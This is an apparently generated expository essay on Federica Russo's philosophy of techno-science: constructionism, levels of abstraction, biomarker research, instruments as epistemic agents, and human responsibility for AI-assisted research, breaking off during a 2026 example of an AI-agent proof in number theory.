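# Federica Russo's "Techno-Scientific Practices" (2022) and Its Bearing on AI

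## The book's thesis and the ideas it builds on

In *Techno-Scientific Practices* (2022), the philosopher Federica Russo argues that science and technology form a single practice of producing knowledge, rejecting the familiar view that science supplies theory and technology applies it. She holds that understanding this practice requires looking at researchers, their instruments and the world they study in relation to each other. She calls such research techno-science, a term that applies wherever scientists need instruments at every stage, from generating data to interpreting them.

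Russo is professor of philosophy and ethics of techno-science at Utrecht University, according to her GESDA profile page, *Federica Russo*. She came to the subject after years of work on causality, modelling and evidence in the health and social sciences. In a 2023 talk, *Exploring the Future of Human-AI Partnerships in Knowledge Production with Federica Russo* (Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics), she said she had not intended the book's central concept for research on AI and found it useful there only later, in work with colleagues.

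### Two philosophies with little contact

Russo traces the separation of science from technology to ancient Greece. In *On the Poietic Character of Technology* (2016), she describes how Greek philosophers ranked epistêmê, demonstrable knowledge of nature, above technê, the craft of making things. People gained knowledge by observing nature, without instruments. Galileo and Bacon instead built machines and intervened in natural processes, but the old ranking persisted, and many philosophers of science continued to treat apparatus as subordinate to theory.

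In the twentieth century the ranking turned into a division between academic fields. Philosophers of science discussed theory, experiment and explanation, and said little about instruments. Philosophers of technology discussed artefacts and the ethics of using them, and said less about how artefacts help people to know things. Russo's evidence, summarised in the 2023 talk, is partly institutional. The two fields have their own conferences and publications. Job advertisements rarely ask for a philosopher of both science and technology, and departments that want a philosopher of technology tend to want ethics as well. Philosophers of technology seldom cite Nancy Cartwright, a core author in the philosophy of science, and few philosophers of science closely read Don Ihde, a major figure in the philosophy of technology. Russo gave no figures, so these are an insider's observations, but anyone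 who knows the journals could check them.

Russo's complaint is mainly about the Anglo-American philosophy of science in which she trained, and she grants exceptions. Philosophy of science in practice, a movement that studies what researchers actually do, has begun to close the gap. French epistemology, a tradition that Anglo-American philosophers largely forgot, never had the sharp divide. The "new experimentalists" insisted that experiments deserve study in their own right and not just as tests of theories. Russo credits them with some attention to the experimental set-up but thinks they left open how the concept of knowledge changes once instruments help produce it.

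According to *Book Launch*, the Institute for Advanced Study's summary for the book's launch in Amsterdam, Russo rejects any attempt simply to "juxtapose" the methods of the two fields. Juxtaposing them is not enough because each field developed its main concepts without the other's subject matter. An account of knowledge as justified true belief, for example, has no obvious place for a machine, and an account of artefacts and their users has none for evidence.

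### The plan of the book

Russo's book has an opening chapter, three parts, and a closing chapter. The first part covers the split between the two philosophies, explains what she means by a practice, introduces the episodes of techno-science she will use, and presents two tools from the philosophy of information. That field, associated with Luciano Floridi, treats information as a basic philosophical concept and as a source of method.

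The middle part is about epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Russo takes established topics in the philosophy of science (modelling and validation, evidence, truth) and asks what instruments and scientists contribute to each. The last chapter of the part is on poiêsis, Greek for "making", her term for the joint production of knowledge by human and artificial epistemic agents. An epistemic agent is anything that takes an active part in producing knowledge, which for Russo includes instruments. In her *Preface to Federica Russo's monograph Techno-Scientific Practices* (2022), the philosopher Mieke Boon describes the gap this part should fill: philosophers accept that scientists use instruments all the time, but lack an account of what that use amounts to.

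Russo first examines how techno-scientists arrive at their claims, then turns to ontology, asking what kind of world those claims suggest. Philosophers of science debating realism have often started instead with an unobservable thing, such as the electron, and asked whether science entitles us to believe in it. Russo's approach follows Floridi and the theorist Karen Barad, whose "ontoepistemology" joins questions about being to questions about knowing. It leads her to favor processes over entities as what is basic in science, and to explain causation as the transmission of information. For instance, a biomarker may matter to an epidemiologist less as a thing in the blood than as a stage on the way from an exposure to a disease.

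### Constructionism

Russo holds that people and instruments produce knowledge, so she has to explain why they are not making it up. She relies on constructionism, Floridi's position midway between realism and constructivism. Realists hold that the world exists independently of whoever studies it and that knowledge describes it, while constructivists hold that groups of researchers construct the world they study. On Floridi's view, knowers build their concepts, models and theories by interacting with a real world, and what that world is like affects what they can know.

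Russo's 2016 paper contrasts three views of knowledge. For the realist, knowledge *describes* its objects; for Kant, it *prescribes* what they are; for the constructionist, it *inscribes* reality with semantic artefacts (concepts, theories and other bearers of meaning, regarded as things somebody made). Floridi connects the constructionist view with an old tradition of "maker's knowledge", which holds that agents know best, or know only, what they have made.

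Russo borrows the philosopher Ronald Giere's point that an instrument responds to only one kind of input, and that its output depends on both the input and how the instrument is built. Careful calibration reduces the instrument's contribution but does not eliminate it. The reading changes with the sample, which is hard to explain if laboratories invent their results. But a machine of another design may give a different reading for the same sample, so it is also hard to treat a reading as a plain copy of the object.

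Many realists could accept all of that, but they disagree with Russo about whether one can remove the instrument's contribution and be left with the object as it is in itself. She cites Hans Radder, a philosopher of science and technology, who doubts it. Realists speak of carving nature at its joints, and Radder replies that where the joints are depends partly on the carving tools.

Some realists have told Russo that talk of "producing" knowledge invites relativism. She answered in the 2023 talk that she does not need to accept relativism, and that she wants to emphasize how much work knowledge takes, since it "does not fall from the sky". This does not fully answer the objection, because people can also work hard at a fiction. The better answer is the other half of constructionism, which says that the world influences what we can know.

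### Levels of abstraction

Floridi's other tool comes from computer science, where a programmer specifies a system by stating which of its features matter and leaving out the rest. Floridi and Sanders (2004) turned this practice into a philosophical method in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, and Floridi restated the method in a paper on the Turing Test.

The method starts from *observables*. An observable is a variable with a type, meaning the range of values it can take, and a statement of the feature it stands for. It does not have to be visible, so a price or a diagnosis can be an observable. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. The analyst adds rules about which values can occur together, and these rules give the system's *behaviour* at that level. If a problem needs several levels, a *gradient of abstractions* collects them and sets the conditions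 for their consistency.

Take a mass spectrometer, a machine that measures the ratio of mass to charge in charged particles. An engineer might choose two observables:

- *m*, the mass-to-charge ratio (a positive number)
- *s*(*m*), the strength of the signal at that ratio (zero or more)

These variables let the engineer ask whether a blood sample gives a signal at, say, *m* = 300, and whether the machine gives the same signal when a technician reruns the sample. But asking whether the donor is likely to develop cancer makes no sense at this level, because there is no variable for donors or for cancer.

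An epidemiologist can describe the same machine as part of a study, with other observables:

- *e*, the donor's exposure to a pollutant (a concentration)
- *b*, whether the donor's sample shows a chosen marker (yes or no)
- *d*, whether the donor later falls ill (yes or no)

The epidemiologist can now answer the question about cancer by checking whether *b* = yes is more common among people with high exposure and whether it predicts *d*. The engineer's question about repeat runs can no longer be asked, because *b* records only the verdict, not the signal behind it. The rule connecting the two levels is that *b* = yes exactly when *s*(300) is above some threshold *t*. If the researchers set *t* too low, they will mistake noise for a marker, and the epidemiologist may draw the wrong conclusion about the disease for a reason that is visible only at the engineer's level.

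Neither description is the true one, but the choice between them is not arbitrary, because a question can only be answered at a level that has the observables it needs. Russo wants the same discipline in philosophy. A philosopher who asks whether a study's evidence supports its conclusion and a sociologist who asks which institutions controlled the equipment may be asking about the same episode at different levels, so they need not be rivals. The launch summary presents the method as a way to pose such questions rigorously and "foster dialogue across levels". The method does not rank the questions, so someone still has to decide which are worth asking.

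### From the moral agent to the scientist

The idea of the knower as a maker has its roots in ethics. Floridi and Sanders (2003), in *Internet Ethics*, begin with the stock example of what you should do if you find a wallet in a restaurant lavatory. The agent enters an existing situation and chooses among the options it offers. Floridi and Sanders call this "situated action ethics" and object that it ignores how the agent came to be in the situation. A visitor to a website has to decide how to behave there, but the webmaster has different responsibilities because they made the site.

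Floridi and Sanders use the term *homo poieticus*, the human being as maker, for an agent who creates situations and takes care of them. They distinguish this figure from *homo faber*, who uses and exploits natural resources, and from *homo ludens*, who plays without the same burden of responsibility. Their ethics is "constructionist" in a related sense, because it covers what people should build as well as how they should react. They give two practical reasons for this shift. In some dilemmas every option is bad, and people needed to act before the dilemma arose. An agent who plans ahead also relies less on moral luck, the circumstances outside anyone's control that help decide how an action turns out. Floridi and Sanders keep reactive ethics too, since a mature agent needs both.

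Virtue ethics already has some of this, because it asks people to construct their own characters, but Floridi and Sanders think it doesn't go far enough. Good characters may be enough to produce a good society in a small, closed community, but in a large, open one, people's combined actions create forces such as inflation and unemployment that no individual can control. Floridi and Sanders therefore extend the maker's responsibility from the self to society and the environment.

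Russo (2012), in *The homo poieticus and the bridge between physis and techne*, adopted Floridi's figure of *homo poieticus* and changed it. Floridi had linked the digital revolution to a renewed tension between *physis*, nature as something to observe, and *technê*. Russo replied that technologies in general raise this tension. She also extended *homo poieticus* to include the techno-scientist, who creates crafts and knowledge, and the philosopher, who creates concepts. For the Greeks, making produced something outside the maker, whereas knowledge was internal, and Russo conceded in the 2023 talk that no Greek philosopher would have accepted her extension.

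Up to this point the makers were people, but Russo added technology in the 2016 paper. To do so, she had to reject two older views. On the "subordination" view, the question is whether science or technology comes first. On the "instrumental" view, technology matters because it improves our access to what already exists, and so helps to show that unobservable things are real. Grover Maxwell had argued in 1962 that we see through a microscope much as we see through spectacles or a windowpane, with no sharp line between the observable and the unobservable. Bas van Fraassen defended the line, and allowed that we see through a telescope but not through a microscope. Ian Hacking answered that we see *with* a microscope, after learning how to use it and with the help of a good deal of theory.

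Russo thinks the exchange misses what happens in research such as the molecular study of environmental disease. The machines there produce numbers rather than extend anyone's eyesight, other machines find correlations among the numbers, and scientists then have to work out what the correlations mean. She concludes that technology takes part in producing the knowledge, though only within the work of a scientific community. She calls the essay "more programmatic than systematic", and it leaves a gap. Instruments do not count as participants just because a laboratory needs them, since it also needs electricity. Her case depends on the stronger claim that instruments shape which data exist and what anyone can conclude from them.

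*Digital Technologies, Ethical Questions, and the Need of an Informational Framework* (Russo, 2018) brings the approach back to ethics. Russo argues against technological determinism, the belief that a new technology sets society on a fixed path. Enthusiasts such as Nicholas Negroponte and pessimists such as Jeremy Rifkin disagree about where the path leads, but on her reading both assume it is fixed. She cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who held instead that technologies open possibilities and people choose which ones to develop. She also rejects the idea that physicists merely discover things while the moral questions start with the engineers who build the bomb, since both kinds of work consist of actions that people can judge.

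The informational framework is meant to help the analyst fix the level of abstraction before judging what is right or wrong. This involves settling whether the problem concerns information as a resource, a product or a target, which agents are involved, and how they created the situation. For a harmful photograph on a social network, the analyst would consider the people who designed the means of spreading it as well as the person who posted it.

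In the 2018 paper, Russo includes artificial agents among the moral agents, who can be responsible for the situations they create. She also writes that responsibility is what sets human beings apart from machines, and that humans cannot delegate it. These claims are hard to reconcile without distinguishing kinds of responsibility, which she does not do there. That task was also outside the scope of the 2022 book. Russo said in the 2023 talk that the book began as philosophy of science and that the normative questions were "next on the agenda".

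## How people and instruments produce knowledge together

Russo's main case is molecular epidemiology, which studies the distribution of exposure and disease in populations by measuring both in samples of blood, urine or breath. Traditional environmental epidemiologists had found robust correlations between kinds of pollution and kinds of illness, but they could not show what happens in the body between exposure and illness. Studies that searched whole genomes for variants associated with a disease also explained less than people had hoped, despite collecting a great deal of data. Some epidemiologists therefore proposed to study exposure as a whole, which they named the *exposome*. It includes external exposure, such as chemicals in air and water, and internal exposure, the biochemical processes that follow inside the body.

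### From a blood sample to a claim about disease

Researchers in the field look for biomarkers, measurable characteristics that indicate a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. Russo's 2016 paper describes the steps in general terms without following a particular marker, so the one used here is invented. It is a molecule in blood plasma that a mass spectrometer registers at *m* = 300, the signal from the earlier example. The researchers want to know whether air pollution raises the level of this molecule and whether the molecule is related to cancer.

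Researchers first need to measure people's exposure to pollution. In some of the European projects that Russo discusses, volunteers carry palm-sized pollution sensors, while their phones log their location and activity, which helps researchers estimate how much air they inhale. The researchers choose the pollutant and recruit the volunteers, and the devices record details that no volunteer could report from memory.

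Someone also has to draw the blood and decide when to do it. In PISCINA, a study of swimmers in chlorinated pools, researchers looked for effects of disinfection by-products in blood, urine and exhaled breath. They had no strong theory for deciding how long after the swim to collect the samples. If the body clears a molecule within an hour, a sample from the next day will not contain it, whichever machine is used.

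A technician prepares the plasma and calibrates the equipment. A liquid chromatograph separates the components, and the spectrometer records their signals as a long list of numbers. The list covers only what the spectrometer can detect. A molecule that does not easily take on a charge barely registers, though another technique, such as nuclear magnetic resonance, might pick it up. This supports the stronger claim that Russo needs, that instruments affect which data exist.

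Researchers then turn to statistical software. The usual tools of epidemiology could not handle hundreds of thousands of possible predictors, so specialists in biostatistics and bioinformatics developed new algorithms. The software corrects for measurement error and checks for correlations that would interfere with a causal conclusion. Exposome researchers then use a design called "meeting in the middle", which Paolo Vineis and Frederica Perera proposed in 2007. One analysis lists the markers associated with exposure, another lists the markers associated with later disease, and the researchers look for markers on both lists. In a 2011 pilot study, Marc Chadeau-Hyam and colleagues compared plasma from 43 people who developed cancer (24 colon, 19 breast) with plasma from 43 controls. The patients had given their samples about seven years before the cancer appeared. The study produced only a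 list of possible intermediate markers.

At this stage, the software can apply any threshold for accepting a correlation, but people still have to choose one by deciding whether it is worse to accept a false marker or miss a real one. Suppose the software tests 10,000 signals, none of which has any real connection with exposure or disease, and the researchers accept any correlation that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time. About 500 signals will get onto each list by chance. If the two analyses are independent, about 25 will be on both (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). A stricter threshold would remove most of these, but if the data also contained a real marker, it might remove that too.

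Even if the molecule at *m* = 300 survives all this, its role in the disease is still open. Paul Schulte, a molecular epidemiologist whom Russo cites, pointed out in 1993 that a marker may represent an event on the way to disease, be a separate event correlated with that one, or merely predict it. If pollution raises the level of the molecule and separately damages cells, the molecule will be on both lists, but blocking it would help nobody. Biologists have to use what they know about the disease, and probably run more experiments, before anyone can say that the pollutant causes cancer through this molecule.

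### Software and close reading

The book also has episodes on the measurement of vitamin D and the ATLAS experiment in high-energy physics. But in her 2023 talk for the Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics, Russo said that she likes to contrast the exposome with the computational history of ideas. Historians of ideas have traditionally relied on close reading. Some now digitise large collections of texts and analyse them with software, and this work differs from the old in more than the number of books it covers.

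Russo calls that a superficial understanding. Before the software can search for an idea, the historians have to decide what an idea is and build what computer scientists call an ontology, an explicit scheme of concepts and the relations between them. The software then finds patterns that close reading alone would not reveal, but it does not replace close reading, which the historians continue to do.

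The humanities example is weaker than the exposome example in one respect, because a historian could read any one of the books without the software, whereas nobody can analyze a blood sample without a machine. It supports the claim that instruments change the questions and the concepts, but not the claim that there would be no data without instruments.

### What other accounts of instruments leave out

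Many philosophers of technology hold that instruments mediate between people and the world. This idea is central to postphenomenology, the school of Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, which studies how technologies shape human experience. In *Synthetic Socio-Technical Systems*, Bisconti, McIntyre and Russo (2024) credit the school with moving beyond the view of technologies as mere tools. Russo still finds the idea of mediation too weak to describe science. A mediator stands between two things that already exist, but researchers largely construct biomarkers by cross-checking data that some machines generate and others analyse.

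Russo is closer to the mediation view than this suggests. In 2016 she wrote of technology "mediating our epistemic access to reality", and one section of the book is titled "Instruments Mediate the Human-Technology Relation". Postphenomenologists can also reply that mediation, as they understand it, already shapes what people encounter. Russo seems to add to the mediation view more than she rejects it.

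Russo is more critical of the idea behind the microscope debate, that instruments augment the senses, because a spectrometer gives numbers rather than a better view. She also doesn't accept that the new machines merely process more data. Epidemiologists, for example, changed the concept of exposure, which now includes processes inside the body.

Davis Baird gives instruments a larger role than any of these accounts. In the discussion after the talk, the philosopher Ramon Alvarado described Baird's project as an attempt to make instruments a source of knowledge independent of theory and experiment. On such a view, a well-made spectrometer bears knowledge even when no one is using it. Russo, who has a section on instruments as "bearers of knowledge", agrees that material objects can encapsulate knowledge. But she does not accept that instruments are an independent source of it, because she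 holds that they contribute only within the work of a scientific community.

### ReDiEM knowledge

Russo criticizes the standard analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, on which a person knows that *p* when *p* is true and the person believes it with good reason. This works well enough for knowing that the train leaves at nine. It is harder to apply when a team concludes that a certain molecule links air pollution to colon cancer. The epidemiologist may be unable to check the spectrometer's calibration, the bioinformatician may be unable to judge the biology, and the software has no beliefs. The team has good reasons for the claim, but perhaps no member has all of them.

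In the talk, Russo described knowledge as "a product of technoscientific activities carried out by epistemic agents". People often express it in propositions, but material objects also hold it, and it depends on social, cultural and material circumstances. Her acronym ReDiEM stands for relational, distributed, embodied and material.

Knowledge is *relational* because concepts depend on other concepts, data on theory, and results on a background of earlier results. Bisconti and colleagues quote Russo's statement in the book that concepts "are not islands". "Biomarker", for instance, means little to someone who lacks the concepts of exposure and disease.

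In Russo's account, knowledge is *distributed* across researchers, communities, instruments, institutions and funding agencies. That could become an excuse for vagueness, and an audience member asked Russo who the "we" in her account was. She answered that for each case one has to be able to say which agents share the knowledge.

The *embodied* part concerns what people know through their bodies. Another questioner brought up the experimenter who can finely adjust a machine but cannot put the skill into words, and Russo said this was exactly what she wanted to include. She also draws on Karen Barad's work on how researchers interact with their instruments.

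Knowledge is *material* because it depends on physical things, including instruments and the surroundings in which people use them. Researchers still publish their results in sentences, and Russo keeps propositional knowledge in her account rather than reducing knowledge to its material side.

Russo calls this a characterisation because she wants to point out aspects that may matter at different moments in different investigations, whereas a definition would set conditions that every case has to meet. A sociologist studying who paid for the spectrometer will care most about distribution, and a philosopher asking how technicians learn to use it will care more about embodiment.

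Russo's loose description of knowledge as relational, distributed, embodied and material does not distinguish it from error, since a false claim about a biomarker can have all four properties. The standard analysis of knowledge rules out false claims by requiring truth, so Russo has to rule them out some other way.

### Validity, evidence and truth

In an abstract for a colloquium at the KLI, a research institute for the life and sustainability sciences, Russo says that the classic concepts of model, evidence, truth and knowledge "need to be redesigned". The clearest example is validity, which philosophers of science usually divide into internal validity (whether the conclusion holds for the people in the study) and external validity (whether it holds for anyone else). Russo proposes a more holistic view, in which the validity of a result depends on the model, the background knowledge, the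 researchers and the instruments together. In the pilot study, for example, the validity of the list of markers depends on the choice of controls, the state of the seven-year-old plasma, the statistical threshold and the machine. But this holistic view doesn't identify which part is at fault when a result fails, so a team still has to test the parts one by one, for example by running the same sample on another machine.

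Russo treats evidence as semantic information, meaning information with content that someone can understand, and holds that models generate evidence. She also questions the hierarchies that rank some kinds of evidence above others. Her account of truth starts from the familiar view that a claim is true if it corresponds to the facts. Following Floridi's theory of truth, she works through five steps: translation, polarisation, normalisation, verification and validation, and correctness. The theory turns a claim into a yes-or-no question and an answer. "This molecule predicts colon cancer" becomes "Does this molecule predict colon cancer?" plus "yes", and the claim is true if "yes" is the correct answer. Russo adds that objectivity depends partly on procedure and that correspondence depends on context. The question about the molecule would then include the patients, the period and the measuring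 technique.

This helps with the realists' worry that "produced" knowledge invites relativism. The constructionist reply was that the world limits what researchers can claim, and exposome research is a practical example. Researchers decide what counts as a marker and where to set the threshold, but they do not decide whether people with high readings later fall ill. The two lists may not overlap, and a marker that looked promising may fail in a new group of patients.

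That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the claims are free inventions. It is less effective against the milder worry that a team with enough freedom over sampling times and thresholds can find an overlap in almost any data, as the 25 spurious markers show. The remedy is to repeat the study with fresh samples and preferably other instruments, which epidemiologists would recommend without drawing on philosophy.

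### Processes and causes

Russo also uses the biomarker case to support her preference for processes over entities, because researchers who look for biomarkers mostly want to understand the continuum from exposure to disease. The case gives her view some support, though a realist can answer that a process in the blood still needs molecules to take part in it.

Russo views causation as the transmission of information, which is general enough to connect a concentration in the air, a molecule in plasma and a diagnosis. It is hard to name one physical quantity that passes from each of these to the next. Epidemiologists trace a signal through noisy data at successive stages, and the book compares this with physicists at the Large Hadron Collider tracing the signatures that decaying particles leave. The generality of information is also a weakness, because a marker that merely predicts a disease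 also carries information about it. To tell a cause from a predictor, researchers still need to know how the disease develops.

### Poiêsis and the agency of instruments

Poiêsis, the joint production of knowledge, requires instruments to be agents of some kind. As Bisconti and colleagues summarise the book's argument, artificial agents are epistemic agents because they process information, and they can change how other agents relate to their environment. This kind of agency does not require consciousness or intention. The spectrometer is an agent in this sense because it turns a sample into readings, which change what the researchers can do next.

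Russo applies the idea to analogue devices as well as to digital technologies, whose effects on their surroundings are easy to see. Drawing on Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, she argues that analogue devices have the same power to a lesser degree, and she describes the role of non-digital instruments as "semi/quasi-autonomous". A mercury thermometer, for example, once made, turns heat into the length of a column without anyone's help. Bisconti and colleagues also treat the capacity as a matter of degree: a word processor has more of it than a typewriter, and a word processor with generative AI has more again.

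Russo argues that people are always in the loop, since they design, use and regulate the machines. Floridi's notion of "in-betweenness" might seem to leave people out, because it includes technologies that stand between two other technologies. Software that takes its input from a spectrometer comes close to this. Other technologies stand between a person and something else, as sunglasses do between a person and the sun, or a remote control between a person and a television. How much people and instruments each contribute has to be worked out for each episode.

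Other philosophers accept much of this description but don't call instruments "agents". Patton (2019) reserves the word for those who can take a stance towards a theory, such as accepting it. To do so, they must understand the theory and its alternatives, and choose between them rationally and for the sake of knowledge. When a thermometer reads 35 degrees, only its user can judge whether to believe the reading. Patton does grant a crude agency to thermostats, which respond to the temperature and correct it, and to robotic telescopes that schedule their own observations, but he traces that agency to the people who design and use them. He calls scientific instruments epistemic tools, while granting that a microscope and a scientist together produce knowledge that neither could produce alone. He allows that advances in AI could change his conclusion.

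Ronald Giere's position is more awkward for Russo, because she relies on him for the idea that scientific cognition extends over people and instruments. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, which discusses the Hubble telescope, he says the agency in such systems is still ordinary human agency. Krist Vaesen objects that Giere's version of distributed cognition has all the features of individual cognition. By contrast, David Watson and Luciano Floridi's *Crowdsourced science* (2016), a study of Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help with research, ascribes epistemic agency to the whole network of users and computers at the system's level of abstraction.

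Some of this dispute is about what "agent" means. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) separates a narrow sense of epistemic agency, which involves forming justified beliefs, from a broad one, which includes contributing to a shared body of knowledge. A spectrometer could be an agent only in the broad sense. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) says instead that a telescope or a statistical procedure can have an indispensable epistemic *function*, provided that people control its inputs, can contest its results and take responsibility for interpreting them.

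Treating agency as a matter of degree answers the objection that Russo has no principled place to draw a line between a thermometer and a learning program, because she does not need one. But it does not specify what an instrument with more agency has more of. The freezer that stores the plasma has a thermostat, so it processes information and changes its environment, yet it seems to contribute nothing to the content of the claim about cancer. Ranking instruments by how much the result would change if a laboratory replaced them does not solve the problem. A different spectrometer might change the result and a different freezer would not, but a contaminated test tube would count as a powerful agent, since replacing it could change the result completely.

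To exclude the tube, Russo would have to add that the instrument responds reliably to the sample, in a way that researchers can check and use. That is a good account of what a spectrometer contributes, but Patton could accept all of it and still call the spectrometer a tool.

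## AI in scientific research and who answers for its results

Whether a spectrometer is an agent or a tool makes little practical difference until a result turns out to be wrong and somebody has to answer for it. Russo thinks a team that reported a false marker could not excuse itself by blaming the software that picked it out, although her account might seem to make responsibility harder to assign because it spreads the work over researchers, machines, institutions and funders.

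### The argument from design

In her talk for the Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics, Russo took up the common complaint that algorithms are gaining so much autonomy that there isn't much anyone can do. She answered that there is a lot people can do, because they design the algorithms. Written out in steps, her argument is roughly this:

1. People and machines produce scientific knowledge together.
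2. People design the machines and decide how much autonomy to give them.
3. People answer for what they decide.
4. Therefore, sharing the work with machines does not reduce human responsibility for the results.

Russo did not state the third step, but the argument depends on it. The step also fits the idea of *homo poieticus*, since Floridi and Sanders hold makers responsible for the situations they create.

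Researchers are epistemically responsible for whether the evidence supports a claim and morally responsible for how the claim affects people. An epidemiologist who carelessly sets a threshold too low has failed epistemically. If a clinic then tells healthy people that they will probably get cancer, the epidemiologist may also have failed morally.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to blame the machine, but it does not quite establish the fourth step. Engineers design spectrometers, and the epidemiologist who buys one has decided only to use it. Deciding how much freedom a program gets is also not the same as deciding what it will do. The argument shows that some people remain responsible, but not that each researcher is as responsible as if they had done all the work by hand.

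### Moral questions before anyone uses the result

As in her 2018 paper, Russo places moral questions inside research as well as in its applications. In the talk she said that the moral question "arises already at the level of knowledge production". She gave the example of biomarkers, saying that the concept is not morally neutral and that researchers who can identify and validate them should ask at the same time what they will do with that knowledge.

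Her example, as she presents it, falls a little short, because what to do with a marker is still a question about use, even if researchers ask it early. Choosing the threshold for a colon cancer marker illustrates her point better, because false positives alarm healthy people and false negatives miss people who will fall ill. Researchers have to weigh these errors before they have a finding to report, so a moral judgment is part of producing the knowledge, whatever anyone later does with it. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk.

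Russo left the full normative analysis for work after the book, so she only sketches an account of responsibility. The discussion after the 2023 seminar at the University of Kansas exposed the weakest point in that account.

### Alvarado's objection

Ramón Alvarado, who writes about AI and scientific instruments, based his objection on the work of Paul Humphreys. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Humphreys examined how instruments and computational methods enhance what people can know. Alvarado said that people build these technologies to do things people cannot do, in ways people cannot. As the technologies improve, their work becomes harder for their makers to follow. People hand over their epistemic agency as this happens, and Alvarado suggested that the exchange might be zero-sum, with people losing whatever the machines gain.

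He added that Humphreys was writing about computer simulations from the 1940s to the 1980s, so the change began long before language models. Alvarado read out the book's closing sentence, where Humphreys concludes that, if he is right, the part of the philosophy of science that deals with knowledge no longer belongs to the humanities. Alvarado therefore thought that Russo, who says she is bringing instruments back into the philosophy of science, was really trying to bring the human back into the loop. Russo agreed that she was doing that as well.

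Humphreys's views support part of this. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) credits him with realizing, about thirty years ago, that a neural network can be useful for gaining knowledge even if nobody understands its inner workings. According to a note in the published version of Alvarado's *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (2023), Humphreys also allowed that artefacts could be fully autonomous epistemic agents. But neither point implies that people lose what machines gain, since a network that is useful for gaining knowledge may leave its users knowing more.

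Alvarado is milder in print than he was at the seminar. In the preprint, Alvarado (2022) describes AI as designed to enhance "our capacities as knowers", which doesn't sound zero-sum. In the published version, he allows that such machines "may be epistemic agents in their own right", and cites Russo's book in support.

The paper also helps with the freezer and the test tube, which are difficult cases for Russo's idea of instruments as agents. Alvarado thinks some accounts of technology in science are so broad that they would give the laboratory's coffee maker a central role in inquiry. He classes AI as an epistemic technology because people design it to be used in inquiry, to work on content such as data, and to do so through operations such as prediction and analysis. A freezer fails the last two conditions because it works on plasma by cooling it.

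The zero-sum claim is the weaker half of the objection, because whether people lose anything by using a technology depends on the case. Epidemiologists gave up nothing when they started using mass spectrometers, since nobody could ever measure the mass of a molecule by eye, but a radiologist who stops reading scans might well lose a skill. The other half is harder to dismiss because it bears on the second and third steps of Russo's argument. Someone who cannot follow what a program does can still decide whether to run it, but has little basis for vouching for a particular result.

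### Russo's reply

Russo said she had no definite position on this and accepted that the gap could be real. A mass spectrometer does something that she "would not be able to do in any possible way". She first suggested considering how much human thinking and design goes into a machine. She granted that this might not be enough, citing the nested algorithms of climate science, which people may be unable to understand however carefully they trace how the algorithms were built.

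She proposed to be "a bit more normative" in such cases. Partners have to be in some kind of dialogue, and a person who has lost all control over what a machine does may no longer be its partner. People can therefore reject a gap that they consider too wide. She also questioned the assumption, which Alvarado attributed to Humphreys, that the new methods are better. She was not sure that they are if nobody understands what the machine does.

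Russo answered the suggestion that all this comes too late by pointing to the history of medicine. Governments introduced drug approval and pharmacovigilance (the monitoring of drugs after they reach the market) gradually, and partly because of scandals. It must have seemed too late then as well. She saw no reason why people could not set rules for AI "from tomorrow on".

The comparison is a fair answer to fatalism, but it does not help Russo with the gap. Regulators mainly use trials to find out whether a drug is safe and effective, and they can approve it without knowing how it works. Alvarado discusses a similar argument by Alex John London, who makes opaque AI look acceptable by pointing out that clinicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Regulating AI strictly like drugs would mean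 accepting a very wide gap as long as the trials went well, and Russo wants to be able to refuse such a gap.

Alvarado replies to London that the need for an explanation depends on who is talking to whom. A patient may accept a treatment that nobody can explain, especially in a crisis, but a doctor who consults a radiologist expects reasons. Conversations in research are mostly like the one between the doctor and the radiologist. This supports Russo's demand for dialogue, but it also makes drug approval a poor model for what she wants.

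A rule that Russo mentioned elsewhere in the talk comes closer. When she became editor of the journal *Digital Society*, its publisher, Springer, told her that authors could not list an AI system as a co-author but should document any use of one. Under this rule, a person is always responsible for the paper, and readers can find out what the AI system did.

Another participant, Denisa Kera, asked who the "we" in Russo's account was, and so who would do all this deciding. A group had just publicly called for AI companies to stop developing models for six months, and she found it ridiculous that this group should speak for everybody. She also worried about moral agency, because companies write the standards and community guidelines that govern what users may do, and users have no say in them. Russo answered that there are several "we"s. In medicine, for instance, drug companies, university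 hospitals and the experts who review evidence for governments are separate communities that need separate regulation. This answer helps identify who is involved in a given case, but Russo did not say who has the right to decide, which Kera also wanted to know.

By this stage Russo was prescribing how research should be done. The statement "people decide how much autonomy machines get" accurately describes a fairly small number of developers and managers, but most scientists take an AI model more or less as they find it. It is a sensible recommendation, but it cannot show that Humphreys was wrong about what is already happening. Russo hoped that poiêsis, her term for joint production, could both describe research and guide it. That is difficult if partnership requires dialogue by definition, because the research with the widest gaps would then not count as joint production, and her account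 would not cover it. She would do better to say that people and machines produce knowledge together in all these cases, but do it well only when people can question the result.

### A proof found by AI agents

Russo's examples predate AI systems that could carry out long stretches of research by themselves. The two cases below are from 2026, and the application of her account to them is this report's, not hers.

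In December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in quadratic fields, the number systems formed by adding the square root of a whole number to the fractions. A finite group, the class group, measures the failure. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistical patterns in these groups. They predicted, for example, that class groups of imaginary quadratic fields, where the square root is of a negative number, have on average exactly 2 elements *x* for which 5*x* = 0, with the group operation written as addition. Mathematicians had settled the corresponding question for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they had not even shown that the average stays bounded.

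According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the proposed proof came from Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents and runs on an internal version of Gemini 4. One of the agents' ideas was to replace the condition 5*x* = 0 with two smaller ones, 2*x* = *y* and 2*y* = −*x*. Together these still give 4*x* = −*x*, so 5*x* = 0, but they bring the problem closer to the one that mathematicians had already solved for 3.

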